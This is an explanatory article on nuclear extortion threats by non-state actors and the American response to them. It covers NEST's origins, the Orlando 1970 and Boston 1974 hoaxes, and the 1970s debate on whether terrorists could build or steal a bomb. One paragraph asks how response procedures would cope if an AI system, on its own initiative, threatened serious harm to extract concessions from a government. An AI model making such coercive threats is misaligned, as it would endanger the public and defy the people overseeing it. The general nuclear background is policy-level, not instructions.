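# Nuclear extortion threats by non-state actors and how governments respond

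## What nuclear extortion is and what a response involves

A nuclear extortion threat is a message that threatens a nuclear explosion, radioactive contamination or an attack on a nuclear facility unless the recipient meets a demand. In the best-known American cases, the demand was for money. Since 1970, mayors, companies and public agencies in the United States have received several hundred such messages, virtually all of them hoaxes. The physicist Cameron Reed puts the number at about 350. The federal government keeps scientists and bomb technicians on call in case a threat is real.

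In a typical case from November 1975, someone signing as "Fision" wrote to the president of the Union Oil Company of California that a 20-kiloton nuclear device, somewhat more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, was hidden on company property around Los Angeles. The FBI investigated, government scientists searched the properties and found no device, and the writer went to prison. Jeffrey Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009) includes the letter and other government files on such cases.

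### Extortion, attack and state threats

The law treats the threat itself as a crime. The 2005 United Nations convention on nuclear terrorism (reprinted by the non-profit NTI, 2021) makes it an offence to threaten a radioactive attack "under circumstances which indicate the credibility of the threat". Demanding radioactive material, a device or a nuclear facility by threat is a separate offence, so the convention also covers an extortionist who wants the material itself. The American statute (text from FindLaw) likewise covers threats that someone could reasonably believe. A threat involving nuclear or radiological material is a crime under US law whether or not the person making it has any, according to the current federal response plan, FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023).

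Lawyers class both nuclear extortion and nuclear attack as nuclear terrorism, but they require different work from a government. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of a study by the US National Academies, identifies terrorists as people who deliberately target civilians and who use violence, or the threat of it, to win attention for an ideology, which an extortionist who wants money may not have.

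The larger difference is that extortion gives the government time to respond. An attacker who wants only the explosion has no reason to send a warning, and the government may learn of the plan from an informant, a radiation alarm or the blast itself. An extortionist has to give the recipient enough time to comply, and American planners based their early procedures on that expectation. SourceWatch's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* reproduces a statement in which an energy official explained that responders would have several days in an extortion scenario, because intelligence and police agencies believed the extortionist would allow time for negotiations. Investigators can also study the text of the message and, if the extortionist wants payment, the arrangements for delivering it.

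Nuclear threats by states are a separate subject. A government that threatens another has a territory and armed forces, and its opponents respond with diplomacy and deterrence. Police investigations and searches play little part. The 2005 convention makes the same distinction. Its preamble, in the official British text from the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 2014), notes that other rules of international law govern the activities of states' military forces. The American response plan also excludes acts of nuclear war. The distinction could be less clear if a state secretly gave a weapon to a group that then made the demand. The National Academies consider this highly unlikely. They regard nuclear forensics, the analysis of a captured device or bomb debris, as a deterrent because it could identify or exclude likely suppliers.

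### The four things threatened

Reed sorts the American threats by what the people making them claimed to have or be able to do: an improvised nuclear device, a stolen weapon, a radiological dispersal device, or an attack on a reactor. These four types differ greatly in how hard they are to carry out and how much harm they would do.

An improvised nuclear device is a nuclear explosive built outside a state weapons programme, or a stolen weapon that someone has altered to work. The Department of Energy's *Improvised Nuclear Device (IND)* entry also covers devices that only look capable of a nuclear explosion and devices that someone merely claims are capable of one. This broad definition suits responders, who have to approach a suspicious device before anyone knows what it is. FEMA's planning estimate is that even a relatively small nuclear explosion in a city could kill tens of thousands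 of people and contaminate hundreds of square miles for years. The National Academies put the possible toll at tens or hundreds of thousands dead, with hundreds of thousands more wounded. They also expect a home-made device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, and prone to going off by accident.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and it grows only if enough of the right material sits close together. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be chemically separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. A small group could hardly do either unnoticed,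 so it would have to steal the material or find a supplier. Design knowledge is easier to get. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought that a small group could possibly design a crude device if it already had the material. The National Academies still call acquiring enough fissile material the "most significant barrier". When a bomb threat arrives, officials can therefore check whether any material is missing, though the answer is only as reliable as the records of whoever was guarding it.

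Stealing a weapon would avoid the difficulty of building one, and the stolen weapon could be far more destructive. Weapons from a state arsenal can be reliable, fairly small and rugged, with yields of up to hundreds of kilotons. But the thief has to get past guards and then past the weapon's use controls, the built-in locks that prevent unauthorised firing. All American weapons have them, but the public knows little about how well other countries' controls work. A thief who could not defeat the locks might still take the weapon apart and use its fissile material in an improvised device. The National Academies do not rule out help from an insider.

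A radiological dispersal device, often called a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It may use explosives, a sprayer, a fan or a building's ventilation system. The radioactive material is much easier to find than fissile material, since hospitals and industry use sources such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, many of them weakly protected. The effects are also smaller than those of a nuclear explosion. According to FEMA, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the conventional explosive would do more bodily harm than the radioactivity. Victims would instead lose the use of the contaminated area. The National Academies describe several city blocks closed during a long and costly clean-up, with economic damage that could outlast the clean-up because people stay afraid. They group dirty bombs with radiological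 exposure devices, which are hidden sources that irradiate passers-by without their knowledge.

At least one threat of this kind involved real radioactive material. In November 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev, who had threatened to detonate radioactive containers in Russian cities, told a television crew where to find one in a Moscow park. The authorities dug up a small explosive package containing caesium-137 from a few inches below the ground.

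An attack on a reactor is the hardest of the four to assess in advance. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its fuel is too dilute. The danger is that an attack releases radioactive material over the surrounding population, and whether that happens depends on what the attacker manages to damage. Reactors have layers of physical protection and safety systems. Reports of sabotage by insiders are rare, but at least one recent case was serious. In August 2014, sabotage by an unidentified party caused the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium to shut down automatically. Intruders have also broken into the computer networks of nuclear facilities. In the publicly reported cases that the National Academies reviewed, they stole data or briefly disabled monitoring systems but caused no radioactive release.

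### Who responds

The same few organizations appear throughout the American record. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates nuclear threats inside the United States and commands the law enforcement response. The Department of Energy has overseen the country's nuclear weapons complex since 1977, when it took over from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had itself taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, employ the people who can judge whether a bomb built from a given sketch would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help to states and cities when they can't handle a disaster on their own. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) takes laboratory experts and their equipment to the scene. It began as the Nuclear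 Emergency Search Team after a November 1974 directive and took its current name in 2002.

NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme. Two NNSA officials, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), described the team as "fundamentally an advisory organ". It is not in charge of the operation, although films tend to show it that way. Most of its members are laboratory volunteers with other jobs who take turns on call, and its annual budget at the time was $260 million. Its work has spread well beyond extortion, and NNSA (2026) lists among its missions accidents with American nuclear weapons, protection of the public from radiological accidents, and forensics.

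### The steps of a response

A full response to a nuclear extortion threat has seven steps:

1. Receive the message: whoever gets it passes it immediately to the FBI.
2. Assess it: specialists carry out a credibility assessment, a structured judgement of whether the author has the will, the technical means and a workable plan to do what the message threatens.
3. Settle command: the government confirms the lead agency, the body that commands the response and to which the others report, which is normally the FBI at home and the State Department abroad.
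4. Search: teams look for the device with radiation detectors that they carry by hand or mount in vehicles and aircraft, while the police look for the author.
5. Render safe: bomb technicians make the device unable to produce a nuclear explosion, with reachback, live advice from weapons laboratory experts, to guide them.
6. Answer the demand: officials decide whether to pay, refuse or play for time, and what to tell the public.
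7. Manage the consequences: if a detonation or release occurs, consequence management begins, which covers rescue, medical care, evacuation and clean-up.

Few threats get that far. Richelson notes that the first assessment often concluded that NEST did not need to respond. When a response goes ahead, the steps overlap. The extortionist's deadline runs from the moment the message arrives, so officials have to consider their answer while the search is still under way. Energy Department teams also start planning for a possible release while efforts to stop it continue, according to NNSA's fact sheet *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*.

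These procedures developed around threats made by people, whom the police can trace, bargain with and arrest. Which of them would still work if an AI system, on its own initiative, threatened serious harm to get something from a government? What have governments prepared for such a threat?

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public evidence on nuclear extortion is American, and much of it is public because of Richelson, who was a senior fellow at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified records. He used freedom of information requests to obtain many of the files behind *Defusing Armageddon*, his history of NEST, and posted twenty-four documents online in January 2009. They include the directive that led to the team's creation, extortion letters, a psychologist's analysis of one of the letters, and an angry internal memo about a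 large exercise. The book adds interviews and a list of threats from 1970 to 1993 that, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, had not been published before.

Censors removed pages from several of the files. Much of the rest of the record comes from people who ran or served in the teams and have an interest in showing that the system works, although the 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is frank about early failures. NEST spoke fairly openly to the press in the mid-1990s but became more secretive after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2021 presidential guidelines on how agencies respond to terrorist threats are classified. The early threats, including the clumsy ones, are therefore much better documented than anything from the past two decades.

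## Orlando 1970, Boston 1974 and the founding of the search team

In October 1970 someone sent a letter threatening to blow up Orlando, Florida, with a nuclear bomb, and the local police had to work out a response on their own. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons complex, had no protocol for such a threat, no search team to send, and no group of weapons scientists on call to read the letter.

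### A note on the mayor's windshield

Two accounts describe the Orlando case in some detail, and they differ. Reed based his on Michael Larson's 2012 talk about NEST to the American Physical Society. The other is in Oman's *Who you gonna call?* (2014), a University of Utah history thesis that follows Richelson's book.

According to Reed, the mayor found a note, typed in red, on his windshield. The writer claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" involving uranium-235 in the city, and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. Oman instead describes a letter to the police department threatening the city with a hydrogen bomb and demanding $1 million. Both accounts could be partly right, since a mayor would pass such a note to the police and a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Reed also describes the note's science as garbled, so the writer may have confused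 the two types of bomb.

The extortionist had given the police a way to reply, and they used it to ask for proof. They received a second note, this one handwritten, with a drawing of the device. An armament officer at a nearby Air Force base looked at the drawing and thought the bomb appeared workable. Reed reports that an "expert" (his quotation marks) found the drawing roughly accurate.

This opinion made the threat look more serious than it was. Someone who handles military bombs is not necessarily qualified to judge a homemade one, and even a perfect drawing is no evidence that its author has any uranium-235. A weapons laboratory could have explained this, but the police had no established way to ask one.

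The police left the money at a vacant house, apparently at the address on the extortionist's second note. Neighbours told officers that a boy sometimes mowed the lawn there. His handwriting matched the note, and the boy, a 14-year-old high school student, confessed. The judge decided against jail and placed him under the supervision of two scientists, hoping they would turn his talents to something better.

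Detectives had solved the case with an address, talkative neighbours and a handwriting comparison. They were lucky that the extortionist was not more careful. Otherwise, they would have had only a drawing that an officer had called workable, and nobody trained to look for the bomb.

### Four more threats, and a van

Richelson's list of threats, as Oman summarises it, has four more between Orlando and Boston. One was against Manhattan, and in another, someone threatened the entire United States with seven atom bombs. The technology site Gizmodo also mentions a March 1973 threat to destroy Chicago. The early threats were all hoaxes, but they convinced Fred Jessen of the Livermore laboratory that the country needed a way to respond to a real one. He set up Project Warmspot, which, according to Reed, used a search van with various radiation detectors.

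Others in the American weapons complex had already hunted for a lost weapon and radioactive debris after B-52 bombers crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. In 1970 a ballistic missile launched from Utah came down in Mexico by mistake, with radioactive cobalt-57 in its nose cone. Searchers found the nose cone from an aircraft flying at 300 feet and 200 miles an hour. This success made scientists wonder whether aircraft could also find a terrorist's bomb, according to a history of NEST in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by two officials, Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd.

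The White House was also worried, though more about theft of nuclear material and attacks on facilities than about extortion letters. On 27 April 1974 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, signed a memorandum on protecting nuclear material inside the United States. Richelson, who published it, notes that Kissinger passed on President Nixon's special concern about sabotage, plutonium contamination and armed attacks by terrorists.

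By the spring of 1974 the government had detectors, at least one search van and people who had looked for missing weapons, but no plan for getting them all to the same city quickly.

### Boston, May 1974

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless $200,000 was left at a particular location. Michigan Public's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders*, a broadcast report for the team's fiftieth anniversary, gives the extortionist's pseudonym as "Captain Midnight". Richelson, in a passage included in the Federation of American Scientists' *A History of NEST* (2009), calls this the government's "first serious nuclear threat". It was at least the first to mobilize the weapons laboratories.

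The FBI asked for technical help. William Chambers, a physicist in the weapons division at Los Alamos, was told to assemble a team and take it to Boston. He had worked on the search at Palomares, and he recruited his Los Alamos colleague Carl Henry, among others. Livermore and EG&G, a contractor that built radiation detectors, also sent experts. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the group.

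Tilden and Boyd, writing about their own predecessors, call the trip "a thoroughgoing debacle". Some people missed their flights, and the scientists landed at one airport and their equipment at another. The team hurriedly rented vans to carry the detectors, then discovered that it had no power drills to install them.

The FBI meanwhile left a bag of counterfeit notes at the place named in the letter, to draw out the extortionist without risking $200,000 of government money. Nobody came for it. The officials decided the threat was a hoax, and the writer disappeared.

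The conclusion that there was no bomb in Boston was almost certainly right, but it was based on the extortionist's silence, and no scientist had confirmed it. The police had not caught the author of the threat, and the specialists who could have searched for a bomb were still sorting out their luggage.

### Did the team search the city?

The scientists sent to Boston in 1974 probably never searched the city. Michigan Public reports that they reached an airbase near Boston but never entered the city, while Oman says the threat ended before they arrived and could begin a search. Both cite Richelson's book, so they amount to one source, although Richelson had interviewed people involved in NEST.

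Other versions suggest that a search took place. *Secret Unit*, an August 1986 Los Angeles Times article, lists Boston among the cities where NEST had searched for nuclear bombs, which cannot be literally true because NEST did not yet exist. Tilden and Boyd write of a "scramble to search for the bomb" and mention the rented vans, which could suggest that the team drove its detectors through the streets. But their details fit Richelson's version better, because a team that could not mount its detectors in its vans could not have searched from them. Most likely, the scientists were still struggling with their equipment at the base when the FBI's trap failed and the emergency ended.

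### What President Ford had to do with it

Popular accounts credit President Gerald Ford with the founding of NEST. The Los Angeles Times reported that he created it by executive order in 1974. According to Tilden and Boyd, Ford was appalled by how poor the response had been and set the team's creation in motion. Michigan Public introduces him as the "then-president" directly after describing the Boston threat.

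Nixon was president during the Boston threat in May 1974 and did not resign until August, so Ford could not have handled it as president. Ford could, however, have heard about the fiasco after taking office and demanded something better. Tilden held senior responsibility for NEST when he wrote his article and may know of evidence for this from inside the department, but the article cites no document.

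The surviving documents suggest that the Atomic Energy Commission created the search organization through its own chain of command, six months after the Boston threat, while Ford was in office. The founding document is a memo from one Commission official to another. It doesn't mention Ford, any other president or an executive order, and the only earlier instruction it cites is a Commission message from January 1973. A president's displeasure could still have prompted the memo, since officials don't always record why they act.

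### General Graves's memo

Major General Ernest Graves, the Commission's assistant general manager for military application, wrote to Mahlon Gates on 18 November 1974. Gates managed the Commission's Nevada Operations Office, which was in charge of the nuclear test site. The January 1973 message had already made him responsible for operating and deploying SANDS, apparently a radiation detection system.

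Graves now gave him a much bigger job. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Responsibility for Search and Detection Operations* (1974), as the memo is titled, he put Gates in charge of planning and running all the Commission's field operations that used radiation detectors to find lost or stolen weapons and nuclear material, or to respond to threats of a nuclear bomb or the spread of radioactive material. Gates had six duties:

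1. Keep plans ready for sending out search teams, using his own resources and those of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.
2. Be prepared to take control of all Commission staff and contractors at the scene, as its senior representative there.
3. Be prepared to contact and support the senior FBI agent, or whichever other official was in overall charge.
4. Keep an up-to-date catalogue of the Commission's special detectors and the equipment that went with them.
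5. Provide logistics and communications for a deployment, including the people to run them.
6. Coordinate the supply of scientific advisers and technical staff from across the weapons programme.

Several of these duties address what had gone wrong in May. Someone with a catalogue of the equipment and a logistics staff would be less likely to forget the drills. The second and third duties settled who would speak for the scientists and whom they would work for, usually the FBI.

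Gates needed approval from Graves's office or the chief of the headquarters operations centre to send out the special detectors. He was also not in charge of disarming a bomb. If the Commission sent experts to help military bomb disposal personnel with a terrorist device, headquarters would direct the experts, and Gates would supply their logistics and communications. He had to request money for planning and preparation in his annual budget, while headquarters would decide how to fund each emergency.

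Graves also gave Gates no method for deciding which threats warranted a search. The government addressed this problem in the credibility programme of 1977–78.

### Why the founding date varies

The Nevada office set up the team in response to Graves's memo and named it NEST, a name that does not appear in the memo. Much of the confusion about when NEST began arises because the memo and the creation of the team were separate steps.

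The Los Angeles Times and *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), a study of extortion letters, date the search team's founding to 1974. The study names the Energy Research and Development Administration as the founder, but that agency did not replace the Atomic Energy Commission until January 1975. Oman, Gizmodo and Time's article on the team, *Nuclear Ninjas*, give the year as 1975.

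Reed writes, more precisely, that Project Warmspot became part of NEST in November 1975, under the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had been abolished ten months earlier, so either the agency or the year is wrong. November 1974, the month of Graves's memo, would fit. A founding in November 1975 would also have left the team hardly any time to prepare for the Union Oil search, since that extortion letter is dated 3 November 1975.

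The search team most likely began with an assignment in November 1974 and took shape over the following months. NEST dates its founding to that assignment and celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2024.

### Scientists with other jobs

Gates staffed NEST with volunteers rather than building a standing force. They kept their posts at the laboratories and their contractors, where they worked on weapons design, diagnostics, health physics or computing, and agreed to join exercises and to travel in a real emergency. Some also helped design the detectors their colleagues would carry. Michigan Public compares the arrangement to a volunteer fire department whose members have high-level security clearances.

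It made sense to staff the team with bomb designers who kept their laboratory jobs. Nuclear threats that call for a field team are rare, so a full-time group would spend most of its time waiting. Designers who stay at a laboratory keep working with the physics and materials that matter in an emergency. The laboratories also had almost all of the relevant knowledge. A Senate committee that reviewed the team in 1996 concluded that no other organization could duplicate it, because of the laboratories' scientific capabilities and field experience.

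NEST was also cheap. According to Energy Department figures in the Los Angeles Times, its budget was $1.5 million in the mid-1970s and $8.7 million in 1986, and most of the money went on equipment. By then the team could call on people from at least 18 academic disciplines and send them out within two hours.

The model's weakness was that nearly all the experts lived in New Mexico, California or Nevada, while an extortionist could pick any city in the country. Even a better-organized team would still have had to cross the continent to reach Boston. Tilden and Boyd report that the difficulty of moving teams far enough, fast enough, worried American leaders from the earliest days.

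### Going public in 1977

The government did not admit that NEST existed during the team's first few years. Graves's memo was classified secret. The Los Angeles Times and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report that Congress did not learn of the team for three years.

Some people outside the laboratories were learning about the response before the government acknowledged the team. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration made a 15-minute film called *A Response to Nuclear Extortion*, which Gizmodo later obtained through a freedom of information request. Its narrator says the film is meant to give "responsible officials" an outline of the problem of nuclear terrorism and the government's ability to respond. Richelson, whom Gizmodo consulted, imagined that it was meant for officials who had to understand the detection process and know about NEST, though not necessarily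 in great detail.

In one scene of the film, a woman discreetly checks a bank vault for radiation. The narrator describes a detector inside an ordinary briefcase, with a small radio receiver for the operator, so that the public never notices the search. Searchers wanted secrecy to avoid frightening a city over what would probably turn out to be a hoax.

According to Richelson, officials decided in 1977 that they would have to acknowledge NEST's existence because the team would need to deal with local police and political leaders during a threat. A team arriving in a strange city may need the police to close a road or a mayor to open a building, and it will have trouble getting that help from people who have never heard of it. Officials acknowledged the team quietly, by giving the press a fact sheet. The scientists' names were still classified when the Los Angeles Times wrote about the team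 nine years later.

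## Could a non-state group carry out the threat? The debate since the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, while the search team was taking shape in Nevada, American scientists and officials argued about whether anyone outside a government could get or build a nuclear bomb. If officials were sure that nobody could, they could ignore extortion letters. Most of the scientists and officials came to accept that a skilled group with fissile material could probably build a crude bomb. They disagreed more about how easily a group could steal the material, and most of all about whether any group would want to try.

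### From Soviet agents to thieves

In 1946 J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told a congressional hearing that someone could smuggle the parts of a bomb into a city like New York and set it off. Officials then had Soviet agents in mind, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

Officials began to worry about nuclear theft in the 1960s, partly because a Pennsylvania plant that made nuclear fuel could not account for more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium in 1965. *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (Blair and Brewer, 1977) reports that investigators found no evidence of theft and thought the plant had probably thrown the uranium out with its scrap. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless set up an office for safeguards, the measures that protect nuclear material and detect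 its loss. In 1967 an outside panel warned the Commission that terrorists or criminals might secretly acquire nuclear weapons or the material to make them. The Commission did not require private owners of nuclear material to guard it until after that warning.

### Taylor's warning

Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed fission bombs at Los Alamos, did more than anyone to publicize the danger. He believed that the nuclear industry guarded its material far too lightly and that a crude bomb was much easier to build than most people assumed. The journalist John McPhee visited nuclear sites with him and wrote a profile of him for The New Yorker, which became the book *The Curve of Binding Energy* in 1974. That same year, Taylor and Mason Willrich, a law professor, published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards*, a study for the Ford Foundation. It argued that better safeguards could keep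 the risk of theft very low.

The two books were strongest on security, because anyone who visited a plant could see how few guards it had. Their claims about bomb-building relied heavily on Taylor's judgement that a few people, possibly one person working alone, could build a bomb if they had the material. But Taylor had spent years designing bombs, and an expert can easily underestimate how hard the work would be for a beginner.

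Others put the number higher. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, quotes one expert in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977) who found three or four people more believable, and a scientist who insisted on at least six, all highly skilled and in different fields. Jenkins considered this a fairly narrow disagreement, and none of these experts thought the job required a government.

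### Bombs on paper

The Livermore laboratory had already tested part of Taylor's claim. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, it asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. The physicists could describe a test to laboratory staff, who told them the likely result. Livermore concluded that their design was credible.

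The experiment was good evidence that keeping designs secret no longer offered much protection, but weaker evidence about what terrorists could do. The physicists had doctorates, salaries, a library and years to work, and nobody was hunting them. They also never had to obtain fissile material or build anything.

Students then repeated the exercise with less help. For *The Plutonium Connection*, a 1975 television documentary, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a bomb from library sources. A year later John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a bomb design as a paper for the physicist Freeman Dyson and became briefly famous. The students showed how much information about bomb design was available in libraries, but a device built from such a design could still fail. Their work gave anyone assessing threat letters another reason not to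 be impressed by drawings like the one from Orlando.

### How well was the material guarded?

If design knowledge was available and fissile material was not, protecting the material mattered more than keeping designs secret. In 1974 a team led by David Rosenbaum, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed the Commission's safeguards. The Commission had just tightened its rules, but the Rosenbaum report called even the new ones inadequate. It recommended immediate improvements and the adoption of a design basis threat, a defined set of attackers that a facility must be able to withstand. American regulators still use a design basis threat to judge the security of nuclear power plants.

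The White House had similar worries. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger warned Nixon that a terrorist group might seize highly enriched uranium and that physical security for nuclear material was "often inadequate". His April 1974 memorandum on domestic safeguards, National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 254, was still prompting reports in 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of civilian nuclear plants, sent the president its *Twelfth Annual Report on Domestic Safeguards*. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 255*, of June 1974, Nixon approved steps to take up the spread of weapons-usable material with other countries.

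In March 1976 the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) set up a joint task force to improve protection at commercial plants that handled significant amounts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors reviewing fifteen such facilities that year assumed that the threat was either one dishonest employee, in any position, or three well-armed and well-trained outsiders, fewer than the eight gunmen who had attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics.

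### The intelligence agencies on motive

American intelligence agencies put more weight on what terrorists wanted. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee judged in *The Likelihood of the Acquisition of Nuclear Weapons by Foreign Terrorist Groups* (8 January 1976) that a foreign group was unlikely to try to acquire and use a nuclear explosive against the United States in the next year or two. The committee had no evidence that any group intended to acquire one.

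It gave three reasons for expecting restraint. Nuclear violence would probably repel far more people than it attracted to a group's cause. It could also unite governments whose rivalries had led them to tolerate terrorism, and together they might destroy the whole movement. Terrorists also preferred quick, cheap operations to long projects that might come to nothing.

The last of these reasons applied especially to a home-made bomb. The committee thought that a sophisticated, well-funded group could manage any single step, from stealing the material to finishing the device, but was fairly unlikely to complete them all. In an invented example, a group with a 70 per cent chance of success at each of six steps would complete all six only about 12 per cent of the time. The committee therefore expected a determined group to try to seize a finished weapon instead, probably an American one stationed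 abroad.

ERDA's representative disagreed. He argued that stealing enough material could be much easier than seizing a weapon, and that officials would have to take seriously any later claim that the thieves had built a bomb.

On extortion, ERDA's argument was stronger than the majority's. A group with stolen material could make a frightening and partly checkable threat without completing a device, so the low odds of completing one were less reassuring than the majority suggested. The majority itself expected extortion to be the main use of a stolen weapon. It thought most groups would want one for blackmail or publicity and would bargain, even reduce their demands, to avoid setting it off, though some might detonate it if pushed to an extreme.

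The memorandum left out American groups and radiological devices, so it covered less than its title might suggest. It also warned that the restraints would probably weaken if terrorist violence kept growing.

Blair and Brewer thought that officials and researchers had become so absorbed in home-made bombs that they had neglected the security of finished weapons, which would be far more destructive. They argued that safeguards should stop terrorists from acquiring "a real or apparent nuclear weapon capability". An apparent capability matters for extortion because a government may have to act on a threat before it knows whether the weapon would work.

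A decade later, the official view had changed little. A 1986 intelligence estimate, *The Likelihood of Nuclear Acts by Terrorist Groups*, put the probability of nuclear terrorism at low to very low. It found that changes in terrorists' capabilities and practices had not raised the likelihood, according to the National Security Archive's *Twenty square blocks of downtown Indianapolis are destroyed in the Mighty Derringer* (2012). It described the danger as "a kind of terrorist not subject to current inhibitions". *The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, by DeLeon, Hoffman and colleagues at RAND (1988), also considered serious acts unlikely but expressed more unease about the trend, because plutonium stocks were growing, some states were sponsoring terrorists, and indiscriminate attacks had increased.

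### Jenkins's reply to the alarm

Jenkins made the fullest case that people were confusing what terrorists could do with what they intended to do. He argued in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) that anything nuclear would attract terrorists because of the fear and publicity it would generate, and in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) that hoaxes and minor incidents were more likely than a bomb. He combined these arguments in a speech to an arms control conference in May 1977.

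He accepted much of what Taylor had said. He thought somebody outside a government could probably build a crude bomb, and that some existing groups had or could acquire the resources. But he saw "a vast area of uncertainty" between what people could do and what anyone had decided to do.

The record up to then showed little sign of such a decision. Between 1969 and 1975, the government recorded 288 threats or incidents of violence at American nuclear facilities. Of these, 240 were bomb threats and 22 were arson, attempted arson or suspicious fires, many of them in rented offices or university laboratories. Jenkins considered only four serious: two fires, a bombing, and the removal of a minute amount of plutonium, possibly by an employee. Even those were serious only for the property involved. The one known casualty was a night watchman, wounded by a fleeing intruder.

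Events abroad were somewhat worse. Terrorists had briefly seized an unfinished reactor in Argentina, someone had planted a 40-pound bomb beside a reactor in Sweden, and a mentally ill man in Austria had contaminated several railway carriages with radioactive material. As far as Jenkins knew, no criminal or terrorist group had ever tried to acquire fissile material for a weapon.

These figures cover trouble at nuclear sites, not extortion letters, and they are limited evidence about a rare event. A few years without a serious attempt cannot rule one out, and a group might prepare without leaving any clues. Jenkins himself said that the first sign could be the attack.

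Jenkins's explanation of motives was more persuasive than the count. "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead," he said. Killing thousands could turn the public against their cause, and terrorists had not yet done all they could with ordinary weapons. Organized crime had a different reason to hold back, because a nuclear threat would challenge the state directly and the state's response could destroy a very profitable business. Jenkins thought that some severely disturbed people might well use a bomb if they had one, but they were the least able to get one.

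Jenkins found a nuclear threat more plausible than a nuclear explosion, although he doubted that blackmailers could use one to make lasting political gains. The word "nuclear" would itself cause much of the fear. A well-publicized hoax could be as alarming as a real weapon if people couldn't tell the difference, and it required no theft, no laboratory and no risk of an accidental explosion. If Jenkins was right, officials should expect many nuclear threats and very few nuclear devices, which is what they found in the 1970s.

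He still supported heavy security and a cautious approach to plutonium, and called himself a "prudent agnostic". He teased both the "Apocalypticians", who assumed that someone bad would eventually do whatever was possible, and those who dismissed the danger because nothing had happened yet. He expected a successful nuclear extortion to encourage imitators, and thought that kinds of terrorists nobody had yet identified might emerge.

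### After Tokyo and September 11

Terrorist groups that sought nuclear weapons appeared in the 1990s. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also pursued nuclear and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, tried to obtain nuclear weapons and declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thieves took kilograms of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium from poorly guarded sites in the former Soviet states. Getting such material had always been the main obstacle to building a bomb, and it became easier to steal just as some groups started looking for it.

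The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, weakened the old assumptions more than any other event. Al-Qaeda wanted mass death as well as an audience. It had also spent a long time gathering intelligence and training several teams whose members were prepared to die. The 1976 committee had not expected such patience from terrorists. The National Academies' discussion of motives, headed "No Longer Just 'A Lot of People Watching'", identifies three types of group that may be drawn to mass killing: those that want destruction for its own sake, those that hope to hasten the end of the world, and those with aims so extreme that an extraordinary weapon may seem appropriate.

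Jenkins's maxim therefore does not hold for all terrorists, though it still describes many of them. Few groups have seriously tried to get a bomb. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, which calls the threat "real and urgent", names only al-Qaeda, groups from the North Caucasus and Aum Shinrikyo as known seekers of nuclear weapons.

These groups strengthened the case for guarding nuclear material more than the case for expecting extortion, since an attacker who wants the explosion itself has no need to bargain. Osama bin Laden made a nuclear threat of sorts in a 1999 interview, when he claimed that al-Qaeda had nuclear and chemical weapons and would use them only in retaliation. No bomb ever appeared, and his claim was more like a nuclear state's deterrent threat than a ransom demand.

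### What changed in security

Governments responded mainly by making the material harder to steal. In the 1990s the United States had begun helping former Soviet states secure their weapons and material, and after 2001 it tightened security requirements at its own government and commercial sites. In 2002 the Group of Eight large economies pledged $20 billion over ten years for similar work. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, required every member state to secure and account for its nuclear material and to outlaw helping terrorists get nuclear weapons.

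The international convention on protecting nuclear material originally covered civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to sabotage and to material used or stored within a country, but did not take effect until 2016. Between 2010 and 2016, a series of summits pushed governments to remove material from vulnerable sites.

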